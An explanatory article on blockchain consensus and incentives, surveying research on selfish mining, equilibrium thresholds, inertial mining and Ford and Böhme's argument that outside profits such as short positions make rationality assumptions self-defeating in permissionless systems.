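# The argument that rational participants undermine blockchain consensus

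## How blockchain consensus works and what it assumes about its participants

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no company or government in charge. In Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most valuable blockchains, the people who run those computers earn coins for keeping the record correctly, and defenders often say that these people would lose more money than they made by breaking the rules. Designers can sometimes prove this about a particular protocol, the set of rules that the computers run, but they usually count only gains and losses inside the system. An outsider who can make money elsewhere, for instance by betting that the coin's price will fall, may profit by joining and breaking the rules. Ford and Böhme (2019) argued in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* that this makes the assumption of profit-seeking behaviour self-defeating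 in any system that anyone can join. They offered the argument as a rough, informal sketch.

### Mining and the longest chain

A Bitcoin transaction names a sender, a receiver and an amount, and it carries a cryptographic signature that only the holder of the sender's private key can produce. The signature keeps strangers from spending Alice's coins, but Alice can still sign two transactions that send the same coins to two people. A bank would catch this because it keeps the authoritative list of balances. Nakamoto's 2008 paper *Bitcoin* set out a design for keeping such a list without a bank, which required a way for strangers to agree on which payment came first.

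Bitcoin is a permissionless system, meaning that anyone in the world can compete to extend the list without proving who they are, and can leave and come back at will. The competitors are called miners. A miner gathers a thousand or two pending transactions into a block and includes a hash of the previous block. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the code unpredictably. The miner then searches for a string of characters that makes the hash of the whole new block begin with a long run of zeros, which can only be done by trying one string after another. *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) gives the example of a block from January 2024 whose hash begins with 19 zeros, a result that a single try has about a one in 75 billion trillion chance of producing. Other miners can check a winning string almost at once, and the string is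 evidence that the finder has done a great deal of computing, which is why the method is called proof of work. Every two weeks or so, the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty so that somebody finds a block every ten minutes on average, however much computing power (called hash power) miners devote to the search.

The finder of a Bitcoin block receives newly created coins and the fees that users attached to the block's transactions. The number of new coins halves roughly every four years, and has fallen from 50 in Bitcoin's early years to 3.125 since April 2024. By Budish's figures, the new coins and fees together have averaged about $250,000 a block in recent years, or $36 million a day.

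Each block contains the hash of the previous block, which links them in a chain. Anyone who wants to alter an old transaction must therefore redo the work for its block and every block after it. The chain can still split if two miners find a block at nearly the same moment or a miner deliberately builds on an older block. Under Nakamoto's longest-chain rule, the official branch is the one with the most computational work in it, and miners are supposed to build there. They have an incentive to do so because the 3.125-coin reward for a block exists only on the branch containing that block, and nobody will accept those coins if everyone else has abandoned the branch.

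Nakamoto also calculated how safe a payment is from a sender who secretly mines a branch without it. Suppose the attacker has a share q of the hash power, the honest miners have p = 1 − q, and the attacker's branch is z blocks behind. Each new block widens the gap by one with probability p and narrows it by one with probability q. The chance of ever catching up is then (q/p)^z when q is smaller than p, and 1 otherwise, so waiting doesn't help against an attacker with half the hash power or more. An attacker with 10% of the hash power who is six blocks behind has a (1/9)^6 chance, or about two in a million. A merchant can't see how long the secret branch is, and Nakamoto's fuller calculation allows for that. By that calculation, to push the risk below 0.1%, the merchant must wait for 5 further blocks against an attacker with 10% of the hash power, 24 against one with 30%, and 340 (more than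 two days) against one with 45%.

In a majority attack, someone who controls more than half of the hash power uses it to rewrite or censor the record. Suppose the attacker sends coins to an exchange and sells them there for dollars. Meanwhile, the attacker mines a private branch that starts just before that payment and sends the same coins to another of the attacker's own accounts. Once the dollars arrive, the attacker publishes the private branch, which is now the longer one, and every miner who follows the rule switches to it. The payment to the exchange disappears from the record, and the attacker has both the dollars and the coins, which is called a double spend. Censorship is simpler because the attacker only has to leave out the unwanted transactions and refuse to build on any block that contains them, since the attacker's own branch will outpace it. Even a majority cannot create coins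 beyond the permitted reward or spend other people's coins, because the other computers reject blocks with invalid transactions.

A greedy attacker with a majority of the hash power could use it either to steal back payments or to mine new coins. Nakamoto argues briefly that such an attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules" than to undermine "the validity of his own wealth". Ford and Böhme note that people still make this argument about both large miners and large holders of coins. It works only if the attacker's wealth is tied up in the system, which Nakamoto assumed.

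### Proof of stake and slashing

Ethereum also ran on proof of work until autumn 2022, when it switched to proof of stake, in which participants vote with coins instead of computation. Anyone who deposits 32 ether (Ethereum's coin) can run a validator. The software picks one validator at random to propose each block, the others vote, and blocks become final once validators holding two thirds of the deposited ether have backed them. Validators earn ether for this work. The deposit also makes possible a punishment that Bitcoin lacks, called slashing, in which a validator shown to have broken the rules automatically loses some or all of its deposit. The offences listed in *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation, all involve self-contradiction, such as signing two different blocks for the same time slot. The two signatures are the evidence, and a validator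 who puts them into a block earns a reward. According to eth2book.info's *Slashing*, besides some smaller penalties, an offender with balance B loses the lesser of B and 3SB/T, where T is the total stake and S is the stake of everyone slashed within 18 days before or after. A lone offender, who has usually just misconfigured a backup machine, therefore loses little, while validators with a third of all stake lose their entire balances if they offend together.

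The thresholds for an attack differ a little from Bitcoin's. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, another page of the documentation, an attacker with more than a third of the stake can stop blocks from becoming final. An attacker with more than half can censor transactions and control new blocks, and one with two thirds can also rewrite final blocks.

### Honest, rational and Byzantine participants

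Every claim that a blockchain is secure assumes something about how its participants behave. An honest participant follows the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it. A Byzantine participant may behave in any way, so the term covers both a crashed machine and a saboteur who will pay to do damage. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must coordinate an attack although some of them are traitors. A rational participant breaks the protocol exactly when doing so raises their expected payoff.

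Rational participants may lie or withhold messages. The rationality assumption rules out only behaviour that loses them money. In practice designers usually count only payoffs inside the system, and whether a participant counts as rational can depend on that choice. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, class as Byzantine anyone who pursues an "unknown utility function", such as a person who values harm to the system. A miner with a secret bet against the currency is Byzantine by this definition, because the designer doesn't know about the bet, even though the miner is acting rationally once the bet is counted.

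A designer who assumes that participants are rational has to show that following the protocol is in their interest. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A protocol is incentive compatible if following it is such an equilibrium. For example, a miner with 10% of Bitcoin's hash power can expect a tenth of a block reward, about 0.31 bitcoins, every ten minutes. In this example, electricity and equipment cost the miner 0.25 bitcoins over the same time, and the chain has split, with one branch six blocks behind the other. The table gives the miner's expected profit per ten minutes in bitcoins, ignoring fees.

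| | The others extend the longest chain | The others extend the shorter branch |
|---|---|---|
| The miner extends the longest chain | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| The miner extends the shorter branch | −0.25 | +0.06 |

When the others extend the longest chain, the miner does best to join them, since switching turns a profit of 0.06 into a loss of 0.25. Every other miner of modest size faces the same choice, so honest mining is a Nash equilibrium of this small game. Another equilibrium is for everybody to move to the shorter branch, because that branch will soon be the longer one and no single miner will want to stay behind.

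The example is much simpler than real mining. Real miners have more than two strategies. One is selfish mining, in which a miner temporarily keeps new blocks secret to win more than a fair share of the rewards. The table also leaves out any payoffs that don't come from mining.

### What designers hope to gain

Assuming that participants are rational makes a protocol easier to design, because the designer only has to defend against profitable attacks, not against attackers willing to lose money to cause disruption. Ford and Böhme acknowledge that protocols that withstand fully Byzantine behaviour tend to be complicated and slow.

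The other attraction is the hope of surviving more misbehaviour. Classical protocols in which participants vote on each decision tolerate fewer than a third of them being Byzantine, and Nakamoto's design raised that limit to one half. To see why the classical limit is a third, suppose there are 3f + 1 voters, f of them Byzantine, and a decision needs 2f + 1 votes. It cannot need more, because the f Byzantine voters may refuse to vote. Any two groups of 2f + 1 voters share at least (2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members. At least one of those is honest and never votes for two conflicting blocks, so two conflicting blocks cannot both be approved. With one more Byzantine voter, every member of the overlap could be Byzantine.

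Researchers worked out the older limits for settings such as a company's own servers, where the main concern is how many machines might fail at once. Budish points out that in a permissionless system someone can acquire the share needed to exceed those limits, so the analysis must also consider what they would gain by doing so. *CoBRA* (2025), a paper on proof-of-stake protocols, makes the related point that it is a strong assumption that two thirds of participants always behave honestly when they are there to make a profit. If a designer could treat most of them as rational instead, the system might need only a minority of honest participants, or none.

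In 2005, Aiyer and colleagues used their Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model, which allows for Byzantine, altruistic (honest) and rational participants, to design a backup service whose members store one another's files. The service could tolerate up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members out of n, even if all the rest were rational. Penalties removed the incentive to cheat. A member who signed a promise to store a file and later returned the wrong data gave the others proof they could use to punish the member, and a member who answered late had to do extra work. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten computers in under four minutes and guaranteed recovery even if three of them failed.

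The conditions were restrictive, though. A trusted authority decided who could join, and the intended users included 30 co-workers and 500 students in a dormitory. The designers could therefore reasonably assume a limit on the number of Byzantine members, and rational members had a future in the system to lose. Aiyer and colleagues did not aim to cover open-membership systems. They also assumed that rational members do not collude, and counted any who did as Byzantine.

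Collusion is a general problem for Nash equilibrium, because the definition considers only one player changing strategy at a time. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, illustrate this with a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoffs by deviating together. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) had already proposed a stricter standard, k-resilience, which requires that no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain, however the coalition deviates. They ruled out a gain for even one member because that person may control the rest of the coalition or pay them to go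 along.

The designer may also misjudge some players' motives. In another game from the 2011 paper, everyone who stays to bargain gets 2 if all stay. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and if anyone leaves, those who stay get 0. No coalition can improve on 2, but a single player who leaves anyway reduces the payoff of everyone who stays to 0. An equilibrium is t-immune if up to t players cannot make the others worse off, whatever they do. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune and also gives coalitions of up to k players no way to gain by deviating, even with the help of the t unpredictable players. A Nash equilibrium is the special case with k = 1 and t = 0.

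(k,t)-robustness is hard to achieve. If sending a message lowers the sender's utility at all, no protocol that depends on messages can be even (1,1)-robust, however many players there are. The unpredictable player might never reply, in which case a rational player does better by not messaging them. Ford and Böhme grant that BAR and (k,t)-robustness sometimes work as promised in closed systems where participants have strong identities, but they doubt that this holds in open systems.

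Researchers have tried to reduce the number of honest participants that consensus requires. In *STAKE*, Naderi and Gramoli (2026) describe a (k,t)-robust protocol that needs only slightly more than a third of its participants to be honest. It pays rational members of a conspiracy to betray it, using the conspirators' deposits. Naderi and Gramoli say the deposit requirement suits regulated blockchains, where validators must satisfy entry rules. In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026) require no honest validators, provided that fewer than a third are Byzantine. They instead assume a network that delivers messages within a known time and at least one honest computer, always online, that stores the record without voting on it. They also observe that slashing deters a rational validator only while the gain from an attack is smaller than the deposit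 at risk, and that the gain from double spending has no natural bound on a blockchain that keeps running.

### Short positions

The outside profit that Ford and Böhme have in mind can come from a short position, which gains when the price of an asset falls. Suppose a coin trades at $50. A trader borrows 1,000 coins and sells them at once for $50,000. A week later the price is $30. The trader buys 1,000 coins for $30,000, returns them to the lender with a fee of $500, and keeps $19,500. If the price had risen to $70 instead, the trader would have lost $20,500.

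Suppose the trader is also a miner and spends $2,000 on an attack that causes the fall. The miner's own coins and equipment lose $8,000 in value as a result. The attack loses $10,000 if we count only what happens inside the system, so a designer who assumes rationality will conclude that nobody would carry it out. But it earns $9,500 once we include the profit from the short position. Ethereum's documentation on attacks says that somebody who stops blocks from becoming final probably wants disruption rather than direct profit, "unless the attacker has some strategic short position(s)".

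## Whether honest mining is an equilibrium inside the system

Ford and Böhme direct their argument at protocols that are incentive compatible when only payoffs inside the system count. If no such protocol exists, the rationality assumption fails even without a short position. Honest mining was an equilibrium in the small mining game above, but real miners can also hide a block or start a new branch. Under Bitcoin's longest-chain rule, whether this is profitable depends mainly on how large the miner is and how other miners treat ties between branches. A rule proposed in 2026 does better, at least in theory.

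### Early results for small miners

*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) starts with the decision whether to mine. Suppose a miner spends C dollars a second, which buys P guesses a second. Finding a block takes G guesses on average and earns V dollars. The miner then earns an average of PV/G dollars a second, and joins if this is more than C. But each new miner raises G for everyone, because the software keeps block production at a fixed rate of R blocks a second. Miners therefore keep joining until their total spending per second equals RV, the total reward per second. If Bitcoin pays out $36 million a day, miners should spend about $36 million a day.

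Miners also have to choose which block to extend. Kroll and colleagues found a Nash equilibrium in which everyone behaves as the standard Bitcoin software does, but also infinitely many equilibria in which they behave differently. The two-branch game above is a small example, since mining on the shorter branch was also an equilibrium.

Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019), in *The blockchain folk theorem*, came to a similar conclusion with a fuller model. Extending the longest chain is a Markov perfect equilibrium in their game, meaning that each miner's choice depends only on the current state of the chain and is a best reply in every state that could arise. However, the game also has equilibria in which the chain forks and the fork persists.

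In effect, both results are about small miners. Kroll and colleagues assumed that all miners face the same decision, with no special equipment or discounts. In the game of Biais and colleagues, miners can't hide blocks, which mainly helps large miners when it is possible. A miner with 2% of the hash power who hides a block will almost always see someone else find the next one, while a miner with 40% has a fair chance of finding two in a row.

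### How selfish mining works

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, introduced selfish mining and showed that it can be profitable for a large miner. They had in mind a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their hash power and split the rewards so that each has a steadier income. The pool has a share α of the hash power, less than half, and everyone else mines honestly. What the pool does depends on how far its secret branch is ahead:

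- **No secret blocks.** If somebody else finds a block, the pool accepts it and mines on top of it. If the pool finds one, it keeps the block secret and mines on top of that, while everyone else works on the old block.
- **One block ahead.** If the pool finds another block, it keeps that secret too and is two ahead. If somebody else finds a block, the pool publishes its own at once, which creates a tie between two branches of equal length.
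- **A tie.** The pool mines on its own branch. A share γ of the honest miners do too, usually because they heard of the pool's block first, and the rest mine on the rival branch. The next block settles the matter. If the pool finds it, the pool earns two rewards. If an honest miner finds it on the pool's branch, each side earns one. If an honest miner finds it on the rival branch, the honest miners earn two and the pool's block is worthless.
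- **Two blocks ahead.** If somebody else finds a block, the pool publishes its whole branch. That branch is one block longer, so everyone switches to it and the honest block is worthless.
- **More than two ahead.** Each time somebody else finds a block, the pool publishes one of its own and stays ahead. It repeats this until its lead shrinks to two.

The pool loses some blocks in ties, but it usually makes the others lose more. Eyal and Sirer worked out how often the pool is in each situation and how many blocks each side then gets into the final chain. The pool's share of all rewards comes to

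R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

A pool with 40% of the hash power and γ = 0, meaning that no honest miner mines on its block in a tie, earns 0.1664 / 0.344 = 48.4% of the rewards. It earns more than 40% because the honest miners lose a larger share of their blocks than it does. Out of 1,000 blocks, the pool finds 400 and loses 59 in ties, leaving 341. The honest miners find 600 and lose 236, leaving 364. The pool therefore has 341 of the 705 blocks that count.

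At first this makes the pool poorer, since it would have earned 400 rewards in the same time by mining honestly. It gains only after the software makes the puzzle easier in response to the chain's slow growth. When blocks are again arriving every ten minutes, the pool collects 484 rewards in the time the chain takes to grow by 1,000 blocks. A pool that tries selfish mining for a few days and then stops will probably lose money.

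The strategy is profitable in the long run if R is greater than α. After we cancel the common factors, this condition becomes 3α − 1 + γ(1 − 2α) > 0, which rearranges to

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

The threshold is a third of the hash power if γ = 0, a quarter if γ = ½, and zero if γ = 1. When γ = 1, the pool takes no risk by hiding a block, because every honest miner will mine on the pool's block in a tie. The table gives the pool's share of the rewards for a few cases.

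| Pool's share of hash power | γ = 0 | γ = ½ | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Eyal and Sirer thought γ could be close to 1, even though the pool publishes its block only after it hears of a rival one. A pool can connect many non-mining computers to the network to listen for new blocks. As soon as one of them hears of a rival block, they all pass on the pool's block instead. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners who see a tie should pick a branch at random, which would fix γ at ½ and the threshold at a quarter. That still left a problem in 2013, when some pools had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's hash power and at times more than a third.

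They also predicted that a selfish mining pool would grow until it had a majority. Above the threshold, each member earns more as the pool grows, so rational miners should join it. This hasn't happened to Bitcoin. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, note that observers have seen little selfish mining there in more than sixteen years. However, a 2024 study by Li, Campajola and Tessone found signs of it on smaller blockchains, especially Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash, and a pool tried it on Monero in 2025. The early losses may be part of the reason it is rare on Bitcoin. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, suggested another partial explanation, which is that the pool must be both large and very well connected.

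### How large a miner must be

Selfish mining is only one way to deviate from honest mining. Soon after its discovery, the blog Freedom to Tinker (2013) pointed out that nobody had proved honest mining to be the most profitable strategy for groups with less than a third of the hash power, even on a perfect network. A proof would have to show that no other strategy earns more.

Sapirshtein and colleagues used a computer to search for the attacker's best strategy. The attacker wants to maximise its share of the blocks, which is a ratio, while the standard methods maximise a sum. To get around this, they guessed a share ρ, then added 1 − ρ to the attacker's score for each of its own blocks in the chain and subtracted ρ for each of the others' blocks. If the best strategy under this scoring averages zero, ρ is the largest share the attacker can get. If the average is positive, the guess was too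 low, and the computer tries again.

The best strategies are only slightly better than Eyal and Sirer's. With γ = 0, a miner with exactly a third of the hash power can get 33.7% of the rewards, compared with 33.3% under Eyal and Sirer's strategy, and one with 47.5% can get 80.2% instead of 78.3%. The improvement comes partly from the fact that a miner who falls a block behind sometimes does better to keep working on its own branch than to accept the longer one. A large miner may therefore break the longest-chain rule as well as the rule about publishing blocks promptly.

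The random tie-breaking that Eyal and Sirer proposed is also less effective against a selfish miner who keeps working on its own branch after falling behind. Under Bitcoin's usual rule, this miner gets no help when it catches up, because the others keep mining on the rival block they received first. If they choose at random, half of them will switch to its branch. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that this lowers the threshold for profitable selfish mining from 25% to 23.2% of mining power.

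Once they allowed for the time blocks take to travel, the threshold disappeared, and every miner, however small, had some profitable deviation. Strictly speaking, then, honest mining under Bitcoin's rule is not an equilibrium on any network with delays. Suppose a miner has, by chance, ended up with a branch of k − 1 blocks competing against a branch of k blocks. Following the rule means giving up all k − 1 blocks. If the miner instead tries to find two more blocks first, failure loses a little extra, but success saves the whole branch. The chance of success doesn't depend on k, so the gamble is worth taking if k is large enough. In 2013 Bitcoin had an accidental fork about once every 60 blocks, and nearly all of these must have been short, so a small miner would hardly ever get the chance to use this strategy, and the expected gain is tiny.

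A pool that already profits from hiding blocks can also attempt a double spend by putting a conflicting payment in its secret branch. If the branch wins, the pool also gets its payment back, and if it loses, the pool is no worse off than with selfish mining alone. Sapirshtein and colleagues conclude that such a pool can attempt double spends for free, so Nakamoto's calculation can bound an attacker's chance of success but can't show that attacking is expensive.

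*Blockchain Mining Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2016) studies two simplified games, using mathematical proofs instead of numerical answers. In the first, miners publish every block immediately but can choose which block to build on. Honest mining is an equilibrium if nobody has more than 36.1% of the hash power, and it stops being one if somebody has more than 45.5%. The paper's experiments put the actual threshold at about 42%. The proof depends on what a miner does when one block behind. If the miner's best response is to give up at that point, the race goes no further and the miner earns exactly its fair share. In the second game, a miner can withhold a block, but everyone immediately learns that the block exists. Honest mining is then an equilibrium if nobody has more than 30.8% of the hash power.

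Later researchers often combine these results to put the threshold between 0.308 and 0.455. The two numbers come from different games, but the range is valid for the game with withholding, because a miner in that game can do everything that a miner in the other can. The range is wider than it needs to be, since Eyal and Sirer's strategy already shows that the threshold can't be above a third.

*Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo, July 2026) closed most of this gap. In its model, a miner can keep several secret branches, stop mining for a while, or mine honestly with part of its hash power and strategically with the rest. The model also replaces γ with two numbers. One is the share of honest miners who side with the deviating miner when it has caught up with the honest chain, and the other is the share who do so when the honest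 chain has caught up with the deviating miner.

To find a safe level of hash power, they assigned a value to every position in the race and used linear programming to check whether any move could raise the miner's expected earnings above its fair share. If no move can, honest mining is the best reply. To find an unsafe level, they calculated the hash power at which at least one of several specific strategies, including Eyal and Sirer's, becomes profitable. They did both calculations with exact fractions for a million combinations of the two tie parameters, and the safe and unsafe levels never differed by more than 0.00000025. For every other combination, they guarantee a difference of less than 0.001.

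Sakurai and colleagues' formulas give a threshold of about 32.9% if honest miners never side with the deviating miner in a tie. If honest miners choose at random, it is about 23.2%, the same as in the 2015 calculation. It falls to zero if they always side with the deviating miner when the honest chain catches up. The formulas can also be corrected for honest blocks wasted by accident. If 2% are wasted, the 32.9% threshold falls to about 32.5%. The correction doesn't cover long accidental races between the deviating miner and the rest, so it doesn't contradict the finding that delays remove the threshold.

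Setting aside delays, Bitcoin's existing rule is incentive compatible only while every miner or pool stays below a certain share of mining power. That share is at most about a third, and possibly much lower, and the protocol cannot keep pools below it.

### If miners live on fees alone

The models so far give every block the same reward, which is a reasonable approximation while most of the reward is new coins. Kiayias and colleagues put fees at about 1.33% of the fixed reward in 2016. But the number of new coins per block keeps halving, and eventually fees will be the only reward. A block's value will then depend on which transactions are waiting.

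Suppose mining no longer creates new coins, and somebody has just found a block containing all the waiting transactions, with fees of 10 bitcoins. Only 0.1 bitcoins of new fees have arrived since. An honest miner would extend that block and compete for the 0.1. A greedier miner could try to replace it with a block that takes 6 bitcoins of the fees and leaves the other 4 for the next miner. If this succeeds, the two branches are tied, and building on the replacement earns 4.1 bitcoins, compared with 0.1 for building on the original. Miners who want the larger reward will choose the replacement. The fees left behind work much like a bribe to the other miners, and even a small miner can offer them.

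In 2016, Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues studied how miners would behave once there are no new coins to earn, only fees. According to *Blockchain Mining Games with Pay Forward* (2019), they found in simulations that an equilibrium exists, but with a growing backlog of unprocessed transactions. A backlog could build up if miners have to leave fees behind to attract the next miner. So even if all miners are below the selfish-mining threshold today, honest mining may not still be an equilibrium after the new coins run out.

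### Inertial mining

Bitcoin's rule makes miners abandon their branch too readily, as soon as somebody shows them a slightly longer one. In April 2026, Mueller-Frank and colleagues proposed a rule called inertial mining that makes miners less ready to switch. As long as there is a single chain, miners extend it and publish their blocks at once, as in Bitcoin. If a competing branch appears, they stay on their current branch unless the other is at least I blocks longer, where I is a number fixed by the rule. If their own branch splits, they all choose the same part at random, using a shared source of random numbers.

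Suppose I is 10, and a selfish pool with a two-block secret branch publishes it when the other miners find their first block. Under Bitcoin's rule, everyone would switch to the pool's branch, but inertial miners stay on their own, so the pool's two blocks are useless unless it gets ten blocks ahead. For a pool with 40% of the hash power that starts level with the others, the chance of ever getting ten blocks ahead is (0.4/0.6)^10, or about 1.7%. The chance of ever getting twenty ahead is about 0.03%.

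That is enough to deal with selfish mining, but an equilibrium requires that no other strategy works either. Mueller-Frank and colleagues proved that inertial mining is an equilibrium if every miner has less than half of the hash power and I is large enough. In their proof, they score each block that a deviating miner finds. For a miner with a share α of the hash power, a block scores 1 − α if it ends up in the longest chain, plus α for every honest block that it knocks out. An honestly mined block scores at most 1 − α. The deviating miner can get more than its fair share of the chain only if its blocks score more than 1 − α on average.

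A miner who hides a block, or attaches it to the wrong place, takes a risk. With probability α, the same miner also finds the next block, and the others may then move to its branch without a contest. The first block survives, but it hasn't knocked out anything, so it scores 1 − α. With probability 1 − α, somebody else finds the next block and the branches have to compete. If a random choice decides between them, the deviating block wins at most half of the time. It then scores at most 1, which is 1 − α for surviving and α for knocking out the honest block at the same height. On average, the score is at most

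α(1 − α) + ½(1 − α) = (1 − α)(½ + α),

which is less than 1 − α whenever α is less than a half. For a miner with 40% of the hash power, deviating blocks score at most 0.54 in this calculation, and honest ones score 0.6.

The calculation leaves out the rare cases in which a secret branch gets I blocks ahead or displaces a long run of honest blocks. When the run is long, the proof assigns the later losses to the first block of the secret branch, so a single block can have a very high score. But the deviating miner has less than half of the hash power and tends to fall behind, so the chance of such a run shrinks exponentially with its length. A large enough I keeps the total below 0.6. The closer a miner is to half of the hash power, the smaller the gap between the two scores, and the larger I has to be.

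No rule can help if a single miner has more than half of the mining power. Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that this miner then ends up with practically all the blocks in every equilibrium, because it can ignore everybody else and still build the longest chain. They also show that a bad equilibrium exists even when no miner has a majority. If everyone extends only their own blocks, the largest miner's chain will eventually be the longest, and nobody else can gain by changing strategy alone. So inertial mining is one equilibrium among several, as honest mining was for Kroll and colleagues and for Biais and colleagues.

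It isn't clear how practical the rule is. Mueller-Frank and colleagues haven't calculated how large I must be, although they expect it to be manageable unless some miner has extremely close to half the mining power. Their model omits network outages, which could leave two groups of honest miners stuck on different branches. They suggest settling forks of a single block at random, without waiting for a lead of I, and believe the proof would still hold. A merchant would also need to know which branch to trust while miners refuse to switch to a longer one. The theorem also considers only one deviating miner at a time, so it doesn't cover two pools acting together that each have 30%, which is below the limit, but have a combined majority.

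Still, it means that Ford and Böhme are arguing against something that exists, a protocol for an open system in which no miner with less than half of the hash power can gain by breaking the rules, as long as miners care only about their share of the blocks.

### What counts as a payoff

Most of these models measure success in the same way, by the miner's long-run share of the blocks in the chain.

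| Model | What a deviating miner can do | What the miner is trying to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues | Enter, leave or choose another branch | Value of block rewards, minus mining costs |
| Biais and colleagues | Choose another branch, but not hide blocks | Block rewards, in the coin of the branch |
| Eyal and Sirer | Hide blocks in one particular way | Share of blocks |
| Sapirshtein and colleagues | Hide blocks or choose another branch | Share of blocks |
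| Kiayias and colleagues | Choose another branch and, in one game, withhold blocks | Share of blocks |
| Sakurai and colleagues | All of these, and split its hash power or pause | Share of blocks |
| Mueller-Frank and colleagues | Hide blocks or choose another branch | Share of blocks |

None of these equilibrium results includes gains made outside the system. The work on fees adds another kind of reward, but miners still collect it from the blockchain. In a separate part of their paper, Kroll and colleagues discussed attacks made for outside gains. They called these Goldfinger attacks, after the film villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more. Their examples of possible attackers include a police or intelligence agency, a protest movement, and somebody with a large short position in Bitcoin. Their equilibrium assumes that no such attacker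 is mining.

Measuring a miner's payoff by its share of blocks also ignores the price of the coin. A miner who ends up with every block gets the highest possible score, even if the coins have become worthless. Mueller-Frank and colleagues acknowledge this about their bad equilibrium, in which they think the other miners would leave and the value of Bitcoin would probably collapse. Kroll and colleagues described how a collapse could feed on itself. A lower price makes mining less rewarding, so people do less of it, which makes the currency easier to attack and lowers confidence further. A miner who owns coins and equipment has a reason to prevent a collapse, and one with a short position has a reason to cause it, but the share of blocks captures neither incentive.

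Some researchers explicitly model the attacker's payoff. Azouvi and Hicks (2019) describe one such approach, rational protocol design, in *SoK*, a survey of game theory in cryptocurrencies. The designer publishes a protocol, and an attacker then picks the most profitable way to attack it. The protocol is secure if the attacker has no incentive to deviate. Badertscher, Garay and colleagues applied this approach to Bitcoin in 2018. Sakurai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that incentives can replace an honest majority if the rewards meet certain conditions. But the modeller still has to decide what the attacker stands to gain, and Azouvi and Hicks warn that an equilibrium proved on paper may mean little in practice if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

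## The argument that a rationality assumption defeats itself

The equilibrium results for mining all fix in advance what a miner can gain. Ford and Böhme ask what happens when a participant can gain in ways the designer didn't count. Other researchers, including Kroll and colleagues with their Goldfinger attacks, had already described attackers with outside motives, but in Ford and Böhme's view they had presented each attack as a separate problem that might be solved. Ford and Böhme wanted a general statement about every open system, whatever its protocol.

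### The premises and the conclusion

Call the system S. The argument has three stated premises:

1. S is permissionless. Anyone can join under an anonymous identity, such as a new cryptographic key, for a modest price at most.
2. S is not the dominant economic power in the world. Some outsiders can raise, at least for a short time, as much money as everything in S is worth.
3. S really depends on its participants not doing some particular thing, such as something that would lose them money. If somebody does it, S visibly fails, or at least becomes noticeably more likely to fail.

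Ford and Böhme conclude that a rational outsider can profit by joining S and doing exactly that. A system secure only against rational participants is therefore insecure, and its designer might as well have assumed Byzantine participants from the start.

Each premise rules out an objection to the argument. If S were not open, courts or the police could punish the attacker. Ford and Böhme think governments can't do this for a permissionless system, because the attacker may be anonymous and may live in a country that doesn't extradite. If S were the biggest economic power in the world, nobody outside it might be able to afford an attack. The third premise rules out the objection that S would survive the misbehaviour anyway. If it would, S is already secure against Byzantine participants and doesn't need the rationality assumption.

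### The attack step by step

Suppose S has run smoothly for some years, and a newcomer, P, is thinking of joining. P can expect only a small fraction of S's total value by following the rules, since the founders and early adopters got most of the rewards. Ford and Böhme describe a plan that could earn P much more.

P first looks for a way to break S. The third premise guarantees that one exists, although P has to be clever enough to find it. P then joins S, buys the hash power or stake the attack requires, and behaves well until it is in position. Meanwhile, P shorts S's coin somewhere else, for example on an exchange that runs on another blockchain, S′, building the position gradually so that nobody guesses the plan. Finally, P breaks S. Traders on S′ see the failure, the price drops, and P buys back the borrowed coins cheaply. P keeps the profit even if S later recovers.

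The plan doesn't require a reliable attack. P only needs to know that S is more likely to fail than other traders think, which P does because nobody else knows that an attack is coming. Ford and Böhme add that even a failed attack may earn a little. If it alerts traders to a weakness in S, the coin's price may fall even though developers quickly fix the problem.

Ford and Böhme compare P with the investors who bet on defaults through credit default swaps before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. A credit default swap pays its buyer if a given borrower fails to repay. In their view, those investors contributed to the crisis and made a lot of money from it.

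### "Metacircular" and the comparison with Gödel

Ford and Böhme call their argument metacircular, which is programmers' term for an interpreter written in the language it interprets. They don't define the word, but they seem to mean that they use the rationality assumption to argue against itself. The designer of S assumes that people pursue profit and concludes that nobody will break S. Ford and Böhme apply the same assumption to people in the wider world and conclude that somebody will break it.

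They also describe the argument as a kind of "Gödel's incompleteness theorem for rationality". In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a mechanical procedure to list, then some statement of arithmetic can't be proved or disproved from it. His proof is in effect a recipe for turning any such set of axioms into a statement that is true exactly when the axioms don't prove it. Adding that statement as a new axiom doesn't help, because the recipe then yields another such statement.

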